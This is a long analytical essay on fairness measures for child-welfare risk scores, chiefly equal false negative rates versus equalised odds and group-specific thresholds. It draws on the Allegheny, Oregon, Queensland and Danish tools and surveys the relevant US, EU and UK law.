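*Fair equality of chances*, a conference poster on the theory of Loi and colleagues, fits equalised odds and equal predictive values to the same formula. In equalised odds, the true outcome justifies unequal treatment, and the decision is the benefit. In equal predictive values, which include equal false omission rates, the decision justifies a difference, and the true outcome is the benefit. Equal false omission rates would require that, among children the agency has left alone, the same share are in need in every group.

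That comparison is useful for deciding which unflagged files to check again, and under Rule 1 it points to group A.

But a child's claim to support comes from being in need, and the decision not to flag the child neither creates nor strengthens that claim, so the false omission rate does not express it. The complaint of a child who went without is "I needed help and did not get it", and the relevant comparison is with other children who needed help. If claims rest on need, then, the false negative rate is the better measure of how well a rule honours them, though the infra-marginality objection still applies to any conclusion about why the rates differ. The objection also applies to the false omission rate, which is higher in group A because the children left out there include 300 who score 0.4, compared with 100 in group B, and not because the rule treats the same score differently in the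 two groups.

The poster's formula also assumes that U is the decision itself, which means that a child in need is better off with a flag than without one. Equal false negative rates distribute a benefit fairly only if this is true.

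## When a flag brings help and when it brings an investigation

A child in need is owed a fair chance of being flagged only if the flag does some good. A flag may lead to an offer of support that the family can decline, an investigation that it cannot refuse, or closer scrutiny before a child returns home from foster care.

Allegheny County uses risk scores both to offer support and to decide on investigations, and *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts the two systems. Hello Baby sorts families into three tiers of early services, and its predictions only need to be moderately good to be useful to staff. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years of a hotline call, and staff use it to decide whether to investigate. If Hello Baby overestimates a family's risk, the family gets an offer it doesn't need, but an overestimate from the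 screening tool may lead a caseworker to question the parents and the children.

Even an offer of help can harm a family. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, points out that being known to children's services can count against a family. During an English trial of a national database of children, one head teacher illegally used the database to reject applicants who had a history with social care. Screening for prevention also flags many families needlessly. In Munro's example, a test correctly flags 90% of abusive families and correctly clears 80% of the others. If 10 in 100 families are abusive, the test flags 27, and 18 of those are not abusive.

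A flag from Oregon's classifier for children returning home from foster care falls somewhere between an offer of help and an investigation. After 17% of past returns, the child was back in care within a year. A false negative is a child who was predicted to do well at home but is back in care within that time. A false positive is a child who was marked as likely to come back but whose return home would have lasted. That child's family may get extra services, or the child may stay in care longer than necessary.

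### Choosing a measure by what the flag does

The best-known rule for choosing a fairness measure comes from Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning for public policy. If an intervention is punitive, such as refusing bail, it harms people the agency selects by mistake, so the measure should focus on false positives. If it is assistive, such as a food subsidy, the harm falls on people in need whom the agency leaves out, so the measure should focus on false negatives. A flow chart called the Fairness Tree uses these distinctions to help readers choose a particular measure.

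For assistive programmes, the chart still leaves a choice between the false negative rate, the false omission rate and the number missed as a share of the whole group. Rodolfa and colleagues recommend comparing recall when a programme can reach only a small fraction of the people in need. Two groups with equal recall also have equal false negative rates, but when both false negative rates are close to 100%, their ratio is close to 1 even if people in need in one group are several times as likely to get help as those in the other.

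Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, applied the rule in the Los Angeles project mentioned earlier. The City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for the 150 people most likely to face a new case or jail booking. More than 18,000 people had one in the next six months, so the false negative rate was above 99% in every racial and ethnic group. Measured by recall, the list considerably under-represented Hispanic people.

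False positives did little harm in Los Angeles. A plan took effect only if the person came back, so a wrong prediction wasted staff time but did not affect the person. The researchers also assumed that people would benefit from the extra attention, and said the office should test this regularly and review the fairness analysis if it proved false. A hotline score lacks the first safeguard, because families it wrongly flags may still be investigated.

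The chapter also suggests going beyond equal recall where historical injustice has caused the difference in need. Its rule of thumb is to make recall proportional to the base rate. In the worked example, the agency would then have to reach twice the share of children in need in group A that it reaches in group B. With 400 places, the false negative rates would be about 38% for group A and 69% for group B, a wider gap than under Rule 1. Even when a flag is plainly helpful, concern for disadvantaged groups does not always lead to equal false negative rates.

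### One flag with several consequences

Rodolfa and colleagues accept that many programmes are neither purely assistive nor purely punitive, and that an agency running one has to consider the harms of both errors together. The Allegheny hotline is such a programme. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff use the score to decide whether to open a formal investigation, provide services or referrals, or offer less intrusive support. An investigation may end with nothing, with services, with monitoring or with the child's removal, and nobody knows which when the score appears.

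In the worked example, whether a flag brings help or an investigation matters a lot in judging the move from Rule 1 to Rule 2, even though the figures are the same in both cases.

| | Group A: Rule 1 | Group A: Rule 2 | Group B: Rule 1 | Group B: Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Flagged and in need | 240 | 200 | 80 | 100 |
| Flagged but not in need | 60 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
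| Share of all children flagged | 30% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |

If a flag gives a child a place on a support programme, group A loses 50 places, 40 of which would have gone to children in need. If a flag starts an investigation, 50 fewer children in group A are investigated, and the gap between the groups in the share of children investigated falls from 20 percentage points to 10. Someone who thinks the agency has long watched group A too closely would welcome that. But 50 more children in group B are investigated, 30 of them needlessly.

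An investigation can also protect one child and harm another. Suppose every flag does some good to a child in need and some harm to any other child. Rule 2 takes 40 useful flags and 10 harmful ones away from group A, so the group gains only if a harmful flag does more than four times as much harm as a useful flag does good. Group B gets 20 more useful flags and 30 more harmful ones, so it gains only if a harmful flag does less than two-thirds as much harm as a useful one does good. If the harm is between two-thirds and four times the good, Rule 2 leaves both groups worse off than Rule 1.

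This also limits the argument that Rule 2 is good for group A because it means lighter surveillance. Of every 100 children who score 0.8, 80 are in need and 20 are not. If a harmful flag does more than four times as much harm as a useful one does good, flagging these children does more harm than good. The agency should then stop investigating them in both groups, because moving investigations from group A to group B would only shift the harm to group B.

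### Why Oregon rejected equal false negative rates alone

Oregon's analysts chose a fairness measure together with a work group. Its members included child protection workers and managers, current and former foster youth, foster parents, and a representative for the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law on Native American children. The published list of members does not include parents whose children were in care.

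*The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* calls equal false negative rates a valued but "incomplete" definition of fairness. It may suit college admissions or loans, where it is reasonable to assume everyone wants the same result. Families and children do not all want the same outcome, and the best place may be home for one child and foster care for another. If Oregon equalised only false negative rates, the tool would miss the same share of failed returns in every group, but it could still wrongly mark many more of one group's successful returns as likely to fail. The analysts rejected equal false positive rates alone and equal precision alone for the same reason, and chose equalised odds, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups.

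They preferred equalised odds to calibration because it encourages a model to use whatever predicts the outcome directly and prevents it from using race as a stand-in. They accepted that the scores would then not be calibrated within groups, and said staff training would have to deal with this.

Their argument is a good reason to care about both errors, but a weaker reason to make both error rates equal, because adding the second condition can mean reaching fewer children in need and making more needless flags. In the worked example, with 400 places, the best rule that satisfies equalised odds misses 52% of the children in need and flags 8% of the others in each group. It reaches 288 children in need and makes 112 needless flags. Rule 2 reaches 300 with 100 needless flags, and Rule 1 reaches 320 with 80. Under equalised odds, the agency would also have to pass over 20 children in group B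 who score 0.8 while flagging 80 who score 0.4, because its decisions there would otherwise be more accurate than in group A. A family worried about needless investigations might prefer Rule 1, which makes the fewest needless flags.

### What social workers and parents said

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 people outside computer science about which fairness tests they would want for a hotline score. Each interview took place by video and lasted about 90 minutes. Eight participants were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. The researchers recruited the parents through their own social media and parent groups, not through the child welfare system.

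Participants explored made-up cases modelled on Allegheny's data, each labelled high or low risk. They compared pairs of cases and said whether the algorithm should treat them alike, both before and after seeing its predictions. They also ranked the features that made cases similar and looked at charts of the algorithm's performance by group. The researchers asked about three tests: leaving a characteristic such as race out of the model, giving every group the same share of high-risk labels, and equalised odds. They repeated the questions for the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

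Eight of the 12 participants favoured equalised odds for all five characteristics. Participants supported equal shares of high-risk labels in 43% of answers, and leaving the characteristic out in 42%. The other four, two students and two parents, rejected equalised odds. One student did not want to lower accuracy for any group and preferred to know where the tool was less accurate, so that staff could find out why. One parent thought it made no sense to deliberately make predictions worse so that the figures matched.

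Some of those in favour would still accept differences between groups. One wanted accuracy to be equal and high but, if it had to differ, would give larger groups the advantage to help more children. Another thought the tool should be more accurate for children of colour because they were at greater risk. One student wanted the share of high-risk labels to follow what research showed about who was being abused. Cheng and colleagues warn that this could reinforce past injustice.

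The study is weak evidence for equalised odds as a policy. The researchers described it as equal accuracy in identifying high-risk and low-risk cases, which is easy to support when nobody has to give anything up. Some participants thought they were being asked whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, and others whether an agency should enforce them. The researchers did not ask about equal false negative rates alone. Participants also disagreed about individual cases. They were unanimous on only one of 14 pairs, where they favoured the child with the more serious allegation.

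### The dispute over the Allegheny tool

Before the hotline score came into use in 2016, Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) note that staff were already making these decisions and making mistakes. They argue that a more accurate tool makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it needlessly stigmatises fewer families and misses fewer chances to protect children. They conclude that there would be "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate measure. They also say that biases affect professional decisions, including people's tendency to judge a failure to act less harshly than a wrongful action.

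Dare and Gambrill take racial disparities in Allegheny County's data seriously, but they distinguish the county's tool from predictive policing. A system that sends police to search young Black men because police have searched them before does nothing to prevent further searches. In Allegheny, a high score leads to an inquiry meant to establish the family's actual level of risk, and then to help. Dare and Gambrill therefore think that errors matter less if the response is supportive and as unintrusive as possible.

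In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agrees that its interventions aim to protect rather than punish. It also says that the prediction leads to an investigation, which is itself the intervention, and that staff can identify the families most in need of services only afterwards. On this account, the intervention may not include any help for the family.

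Analysts working with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, dispute that the response to a flag is supportive. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes child welfare as a system that watches and separates families, especially Black and Indigenous ones, and treats poverty as a personal failing. It cites estimates that more than half of Black children in the United States will be investigated by the age of 18 and that more than one in ten will be placed in foster care. In the county's data, the tool's rules would have labelled 33% of Black households "high risk", compared with 20% of other households.

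The analysts argue that part of the problem is that the county labels a whole household by its highest-scoring child. If someone reports concerns about a five-year-old who scores 5 out of 20, but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, the household is labeled high risk, and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. Some inputs are also permanent, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail or ever been eligible for certain benefits. Removing these inputs lowered the usual measure of how well the tool ranks children by risk only slightly, from 0.739 to 0.737.

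The ACLU analysts calculate false positive rates but decline to say which fairness test the tool should pass. The tool predicts removal, which is the agency's own action and which the tool can influence, so it is unclear what counts as an error. They also think that a model can pass such tests and still make an oppressive system worse. Equalising false negative rates would not answer that objection, because a missed child would be one the agency had not flagged but later removed.

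The two sides disagree about values and about whether families are better off after a caseworker contacts them. Dare and Gambrill approve of the tool only if the services that follow are effective, and ask what good it would do to diagnose more asthma if nobody treated it. If the ACLU is right about what follows an investigation, the tool does not meet their condition.

### Do flagged children benefit?

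The evidence on investigations is mixed. Guts and Growth's *How Helpful is a Referral to Child Protective Services* (2023) summarises a study by Evangelist and colleagues of children born in 20 American cities. The researchers found no evidence that contact with the child welfare system had improved the children's wellbeing at age 15. They used statistical weights to make families with and without contact comparable, but families with contact may have problems that surveys do not record, which could hide a benefit.

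*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from a randomised trial. When hotline teams had a risk score, hospital admissions for child injuries fell, and Black children came under less surveillance. The teams saw the score only when deciding whether to pass a report on, and investigators never saw it. The most likely explanation is that the teams chose different families to investigate. This change would probably not have reduced injuries if investigations protected nobody, so the trial suggests that investigations help some children and that it matters which children are investigated.

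Some investigators remove children more readily than others, so studies of foster care compare children whose cases were assigned to different investigators more or less at random. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that in Michigan foster care substantially reduced adult arrests, convictions and imprisonment among children at the margin, meaning those whom one investigator would have removed and another would not. It also improved their safety and schooling. By contrast, an earlier, similar comparison in Illinois found that children at the margin, especially older ones, tended to do better at home. Neither result is much evidence about the larger number of children who are investigated but never close to removal.

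The Michigan findings also bear on the decision to send a child home. *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) found that the gains appeared after children had left foster care, when most were back with their birth parents, and suggests that improvements by the parents were an important cause. This supports scrutiny before a return if the scrutiny gives parents time and help to change. The findings do not show that a longer stay in care is useful in itself.

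A score can also flag the right children and still achieve little. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) cites a study in which Rapid Safety Feedback, the programme that Illinois dropped, did not reduce later maltreatment. Munro argues that before screening families for early help, an agency needs to know what share of them benefit, by how much, and whether the service harms any. For many services the answers are unknown, but there is good evidence about money. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) reports a growing body of research showing that family income has a causal effect on maltreatment and on involvement with child protective services. A flag that brought money would probably help a low-income family even if the score had overstated the risk to the child. The case for equal false negative rates is strongest for flags of that kind.

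## Using different thresholds for different groups

Equalising false negative rates usually means that two children with the same risk score get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Group-specific thresholds make this explicit. Under Rule 2, a child in group A who scores 0.8 can lose a place to a child in group B who scores 0.4, and many people find that unfair whatever the error rates are.

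### The equal-treatment objection

Suppose the parents of the child in group A ask why their child did not get the place. The agency thinks their child has an 80% chance of being in need, twice that of the child who got the place. A child in group B with the same score would have been certain of a place. The only honest explanation is that a single threshold would have missed a smaller share of the children in need in group A than in group B. The parents can fairly reply that their child did not cause this and gains nothing from the places that went to other children in group A.

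The objection is that children with equal scores get unequal chances, and that a child at lower risk can get a place ahead of a child at higher risk. Only the first complaint applies to Rule 3, which has 500 places. It accepts children who score 0.4 in group B and rejects children with the same score in group A, but every child who scores 0.8 gets a place. Adding places can therefore stop lower-risk children from going ahead of higher-risk ones, but children with equal scores will be treated unequally as long as the thresholds differ.

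A common reply is that a single threshold is not neutral either, because an agency that chooses Rule 1 knows it will miss a larger share of the children in need in group B. But although Rule 1 produces unequal results, it treats children with equal scores alike. The agency does have to justify Rule 1 as well, but the reply gives the child at 0.8 no reason to accept being worse off under Rule 2.

The objection also depends on a score meaning the same thing in both groups. Suppose group B's files contained so little information that its children who scored 0.4 were in need as often as group A's children who scored 0.8. A lower threshold for group B would then treat children who are equally likely to be in need the same way, which a single threshold would not. Where this is true, the objection fails. But an agency with good enough evidence to know this could correct the scores and return to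 a single threshold.

Oregon's analysts respond to the objection in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*. In their tool for children returning from foster care, the evidence needed to raise a child's risk score depends on the child's race or ethnicity. They argue that other ways of correcting unfairness also treat groups differently, only less visibly, and that the different treatment serves "service equity", a core value of their department. That states a goal but doesn't justify the loss to a child who is worse off because of it. The argument is easier to accept in Oregon than under Rule 2, because Oregon's thresholds sort children into risk tiers and do not ration a fixed number of places.

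### Keeping the group out of the decision

Some developers try to equalise results between groups by using group membership only in training, where they penalise the model for unequal results. The finished model does not take a person's group as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that such models still treat groups differently, and do so less efficiently than separate thresholds.

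The model can narrow the gap only by using other features that are related to the group. If those features identify the group completely, the model can reproduce any set of separate thresholds, but the thresholds are hidden. If they identify it only partly, the model favours people who look typical of the group it is meant to help.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated hiring data on 2,000 people. Past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had five, and women tended to have longer hair. A standard method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience would not otherwise have been enough.

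They then used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to imitate past bias. Under the method, 43 applicants lost their places, five of them women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, and could raise it no further. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, a trivial gain, but they could also reach nearly 100% with less than one percent more error.

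These results concern equal selection rates, and the proofs also cover equal false positive rates. Lipton and colleagues say the results do not directly apply to equal opportunity, but a theorem by Hardt and colleagues covers that case. If the score is the best possible estimate from everything the agency knows, no rule with equal false negative rates can do better than the best such rule that uses only the score and the group. A rule that equalizes these rates while ignoring the group therefore cannot beat separate thresholds.

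In the worked example, suppose that at every score 75% of the children in group B attend a certain clinic, compared with 25% in group A, and that attendance adds no information about need beyond the score. An agency allowed to use attendance but not group can equalise the false negative rates with 400 places, but it reaches at most about 278 children in need, compared with 300 under Rule 2. It takes places from about ten children in group B who score 0.8 but do not attend the clinic, and gives about 53 places to children in group A who score 0.4 and attend.

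Such methods also reward developers for adding features that predict the group but not the outcome, as Lipton and colleagues point out. For example, a children's agency would have a reason to record the language a family speaks at home just to guess its ethnicity. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that, because of the incentives they create, these methods may amplify the injustice they are supposed to correct. The methods also distort the scores, so a caseworker can no longer be sure what a score of 0.4 means.

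Oregon's analysts rejected them for practical reasons. Staff could not have seen how the correction worked, and the analysts would have had to rebuild it for every new type of model. They also considered removing traces of race from the data before training, but with more than 500 features, they could not anticipate every combination that would reveal it.

### Deciding by chance

Hardt and colleagues show that, if the scores are fine-grained, one fixed threshold for each group is enough to equalise false negative rates without a lottery. Rule 2 involves drawing lots only because many children share the same score.

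Equalised odds is harder to satisfy, because fixed thresholds that match the false negative rates may leave the false positive rates unequal. Hardt and colleagues solve this by setting two thresholds within a group. The agency flags everyone above the upper threshold, nobody below the lower one, and people in between at random with a set probability. This makes decisions in the better-predicted group worse, until its error rates match the other group's.

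Oregon wanted equalised odds but refused to use randomness to achieve it. Its analysts say that randomness is not a viable option for people who work in child welfare, because chance would sometimes determine whether a child got a risk score of 1 or 2. They do not elaborate, but a caseworker may have to explain a decision to parents or a judge, and a random draw would not be an adequate explanation. A lottery for the last place among children with equal scores is at least openly random, whereas a random risk score looks like a finding about the family. Without randomness, Oregon's procedure will almost never make both error rates exactly equal.

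### Better information

The table compares the methods in the worked example, with 400 places.

| Method | Does the decision depend on the child's group? | False negative rate in both groups | Children in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds (Rule 2) | Yes | 50% | 300 |
| Equalised odds, using chance | Yes | 52% | 288 |
| Group-blind rule using clinic attendance | Only through the clinic | 54% | 278 |
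| One threshold, with better information on group B | No | 47% | 320 |

Better information gives the best result and avoids the equal-treatment objection, since every child faces the same threshold. But the last row relies on the earlier assumption that new information would separate group B's children at 0.4 cleanly into high and low scores. Real information is rarely that good, so the gap may remain. Collecting it also means asking families in group B more questions, and some of them may want less attention from the agency. An agency should still try this before it considers separate thresholds, since it is the only method in the table that does not make some children worse off because of their group.

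### The law in the United States

No court in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom has ruled on separate thresholds in a risk score for children's services. How existing law applies depends heavily on which groups the agency is comparing.

The equal protection clause of the US Constitution binds state and county agencies. Courts apply strict scrutiny to government rules that treat people differently by race, which means the rules must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. It reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. The same is true of 400 places on a support programme. The Court also criticised broad racial categories as imprecise. Oregon's tool groups Hispanic, Pacific Islander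 and Asian children together because some samples were too small to use separately.

Protecting children is surely a compelling interest. But an agency would have difficulty showing that race-specific thresholds serve that interest, because Rule 2 reaches 20 fewer children in need than Rule 1. An agency with evidence that its scores understate need in one racial group would have a better case, but would have to explain why it could not correct the scores without using race.

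Thresholds that differ by sex face a less demanding but still hard test, and thresholds that differ by age or housing status face a much easier one. The law is less clear for Native American children. The Supreme Court has treated tribal membership as a political rather than racial status, but in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) it declined to decide an equal protection challenge to the Indian Child Welfare Act because nobody in the case had standing. The Court also has not decided whether a model classifies by race if its developers used race only in training. The nearest case on risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed COMPAS to consider sex because this made it more accurate, but the defendant had not brought an equal protection claim.

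Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all child welfare agencies and state schools. For over 50 years, federal regulations under Title VI also prohibited neutral practices that had an unjustified disparate impact. A threshold that missed far more children in one racial group might have had such an impact. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private citizens could not sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the federal government.

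Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, as Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI* describes. A final rule from the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), effective on 10 December, removed disparate-impact liability from the department's own Title VI regulations. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June. Both final rules cover organisations that receive money from those departments. Most federal money for child welfare comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, which has its own regulations.

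Treating people differently by race is still unlawful under Title VI, as the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) notes. The federal government's current position therefore favours a single threshold over race-specific ones, whatever the gap in false negative rates. Neutral criteria also carry some legal risk. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that the new rule is in tension with the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of such criteria. State law may also differ. A 2003 Illinois statute, for example, lets people sue state and local government over methods that have a discriminatory effect.

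### The law in the European Union

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant or withdraw them. The reason, given in *Recital 58*, is that people who depend on such services are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. Developers of high-risk systems must look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct them. The Act does not specify a measure of fairness, so it does not require equal false negative rates.

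The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes in this category, for example, a system that sets priorities for a limited number of home-care hours. By analogy, a system that ranks children for 400 places would also belong. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the category unless the authority uses its results to prioritise or exclude people. None of the Commission's examples of decisions on benefits and services concerns child protection. It is unclear whether a hotline score belongs in the category, since families do not apply for an investigation.

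These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amending law also widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. Previously only the developers of high-risk systems had this permission. The new Article 4a, which already applies, extends it to the authorities that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be insufficient for the purpose, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. These conditions suit an audit or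 a one-off adjustment to a model, but separate thresholds by ethnicity would require the agency to look up each child's ethnicity at every decision. No court has decided whether Article 4a permits that.

Permission to process the data would not make the thresholds lawful. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct discrimination in areas including social protection and education, but allows states to take positive action to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. In the closest ruling, *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to adequately qualified women over better qualified men. Choosing a child at 0.4 over a child at 0.8 looks uncomfortably similar, although the Court might judge help for children differently from job appointments.

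### The law in the United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, prohibits public authorities from treating a person less favourably because of race or sex, even with good intentions. A race-specific threshold would be unlawful unless it qualified as positive action under section 158, which allows proportionate measures to overcome a disadvantage or meet a different need. The Act does not protect people under 18 from age discrimination in public services, so a council may set different thresholds for toddlers and teenagers.

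In a 2020 case about Hackney in London, the Supreme Court held that a housing charity could let its homes almost entirely to Orthodox Jewish families, who faced discrimination and other disadvantages in finding housing. The Court found this positive action proportionate even though a mother of four with the council's highest priority for housing could not get one of the homes. But the charity had only about 1% of the borough's social housing, whereas an agency using Rule 2 would apply separate thresholds to every place it had.

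A single threshold could also be unlawful, as indirect discrimination, if it put one group at a particular disadvantage and the council could not justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reaching 20 more children in need would be a strong justification. A court would first have to decide whom to compare. Among children in need, those in group B are more likely to be missed, but among all children, those in group A are more likely to be in need and missed. No court has yet said which comparison determines the disadvantage.

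The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Act, requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It governs how they reach a decision and does not guarantee a result. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not accept the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse. A council that buys a risk score without asking how many children the score misses in each group risks breaching the duty in the same way. If it does ask, finds a gap, considers it seriously and keeps a single threshold, it may well have met the duty.

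## Children whose need is never recorded

To compare its risk score's false negative rates across groups, a council has to know which of the children it passed over were in need. Nobody from the council visited them, so it usually knows only what reached its files later, such as a second report or a removal from home. These records can differ from actual need because they depend partly on who gets reported and watched. The council's decisions also affect them, because support may prevent harm that would otherwise have been recorded.

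### Need that nobody records

Under Rule 2, group B has 200 children recorded as in need. The agency missed 100 of them, so the false negative rate is 50%, the same as in group A. Now suppose another 100 children in group B were in need but were never recorded as such, and the agency flagged none of them. The agency then missed 200 of 300 children in need, and the true rate is 66.7%. If group A's records are complete, the agency believes it treats the groups equally while it misses half of the children in need in group A and two-thirds in group B. The agency can't detect this from the scores, because they match the same incomplete records.

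Missing records distort the false negative rate when need is recorded at different rates for flagged and unflagged children. If the files included only two-thirds of the children in need in group B, but that share was the same for flagged and unflagged children, the false negative rate would still be correct. But caseworkers visit flagged children at home and record what they find, while need among unflagged children is recorded only if somebody else notices it. The recorded rate therefore tends to be too low, especially in groups that teachers, doctors and neighbours see less of.

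Many of the children who are passed over are identified later. In California, most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated, according to *Better Together?*. These children count as missed only because someone reported them again.

No outcome in an agency's files avoids the problem. Many tools predict removal to foster care. *Better Together?* describes removal as one of the firmer signs of severe concern available to agencies, although staff have some discretion over it. The first version of the Allegheny tool also predicted repeat reports. According to *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, the model for repeat reports gave high scores to children in custody disputes, whom people reported repeatedly, and it over-represented Black children. The county stopped predicting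 repeat reports and continued to predict removal.

The length of the follow-up also affects whose need is recorded. Baumann looked at the 100 Allegheny tenants facing eviction whom a model ranked in May 2019 as most likely to become homeless. Within a year 25 had become homeless, and within four years 32 had. With a one-year window, the seven who became homeless later count as false positives. A tenant the model did not select who became homeless in the second year would count as never having been in need.

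### Queensland's family risk assessment

Jenkins and Tilbury (2024), in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, measured the false negative and false positive rates of a tool that child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, must complete in every investigation. The tool adds up points for 28 items, such as earlier investigations or a parent's drug problem, and rates the child's risk as low, moderate or high. It recommends intervention only for a high rating. The study followed 17,851 children whose cases the state investigated in 2018, and counted a child as having needed intervention if there was a new investigation within 12 months.

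| | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated in 2018 | 6,276 | 11,575 |
| Investigated again within 12 months | 1,755 | 2,377 |
| Of these, not flagged (false negative rate) | 684 (39.0%) | 1,403 (59.0%) |
| Not investigated again | 4,521 | 9,198 |
| Of these, flagged (false positive rate) | 2,209 (48.9%) | 2,920 (31.7%) |

The tool is unfair to non-Indigenous children by the test of equal false negative rates. But Jenkins and Tilbury conclude that it is unfair to Indigenous children, mainly because needless flags add to their heavy over-representation in the system. Among children who were later investigated again, caseworkers, who make the final decision, had opened a case for only 20% of the Indigenous children and 14% of the non-Indigenous children.

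Both conclusions depend on what a new investigation means. In 2019–20, Indigenous children in Queensland were about five times as likely as other children to be the subject of a maltreatment report. This difference could affect the figures in at least two ways.

Need may go unrecorded less often among Indigenous children because they receive closer attention. Suppose that 500 non-Indigenous children whom the tool did not flag came to harm that no one reported. Counting them would raise the false negative rate for non-Indigenous children to 1,903 out of 2,877, or 66%, and widen the gap between the groups.

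Alternatively, professionals may report some Indigenous families again because they are watching those families, even though the children are safe. Suppose this was true of about 600 of the 1,071 Indigenous children whom the tool flagged and the state investigated again. The false negative rate for Indigenous children would then be 684 out of 1,155, or 59%, and the gap would vanish. Their false positive rate would rise from 49% to 55%.

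The tool's design makes the second possibility more worrying. Several of its items count past contact with the authorities, and the outcome is another contact, so a closely watched family is more likely both to get a high rating and to have another contact, whatever is happening at home. Jenkins and Tilbury found that 21 of the 28 items were more common among Indigenous children, and that each of these was more closely related to Indigenous status than to a new investigation. Even with all 28 items held constant, Indigenous children were 1.24 times as likely to be investigated again. The study does not establish how many of the new investigations were unwarranted, and Jenkins and Tilbury say that administrative data alone cannot show whether a new investigation is a valid sign of maltreatment.

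Unrecorded need among Indigenous children could also close the gap, for example if parents avoided doctors and teachers for fear of losing their children. But more than a third of the children whom the tool did not flag and the state did not investigate again (about 860 of 2,312) would have to be children with unrecorded need.

### Denmark's Decision Support

In Denmark, a research team built Decision Support, a tool to help social workers assess reports of concern about children, and tested it on 208 cases in two municipalities in 2018 and 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, audited the tool after obtaining the model's formula through a freedom of information request. They could not calculate error rates because they did not get the training data or any evaluation of the final model, but they could still see what the model treated as maltreatment and how it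 scored invented children.

The developers counted a child as maltreated if any of three things happened within six months of a report:

- the authorities placed the child outside the home
- they received a severe report, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse, a crime by the child, or a parent's substance abuse
- they began a preventive measure, a legal category that runs from practical or financial help to places in youth clubs and foster care

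Social workers decide on placements and preventive measures, so a high score could prompt an action that makes the score look correct. In the pilot, social workers changed their own rating in 21% of cases after seeing the tool's. Low scores can hide missed children in a similar way. If a social worker does nothing because of a low score, the child counts as well treated unless a severe report arrives within six months. A false negative rate based on this outcome would look better the more often staff relied on mistaken low scores.

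The outcome may also reflect poverty rather than maltreatment, since wealthier parents can pay for help that never appears in municipal files. Hansen and colleagues found that poorer municipalities started more preventive measures, but they did not know which of these measures the developers had included.

Age had the largest effect on the score, which runs from 1 to 10. With every other input at zero, a newborn scores 1 and a 17-year-old scores 8. A one-year-old also scores 8 if the authorities have received a report that the child was physically or sexually abused. In the pilot, someone reported suspected neglect of a two-year-old, and the tool gave the child a score of 1. The social worker had rated the child's risk at 9 and kept that rating.

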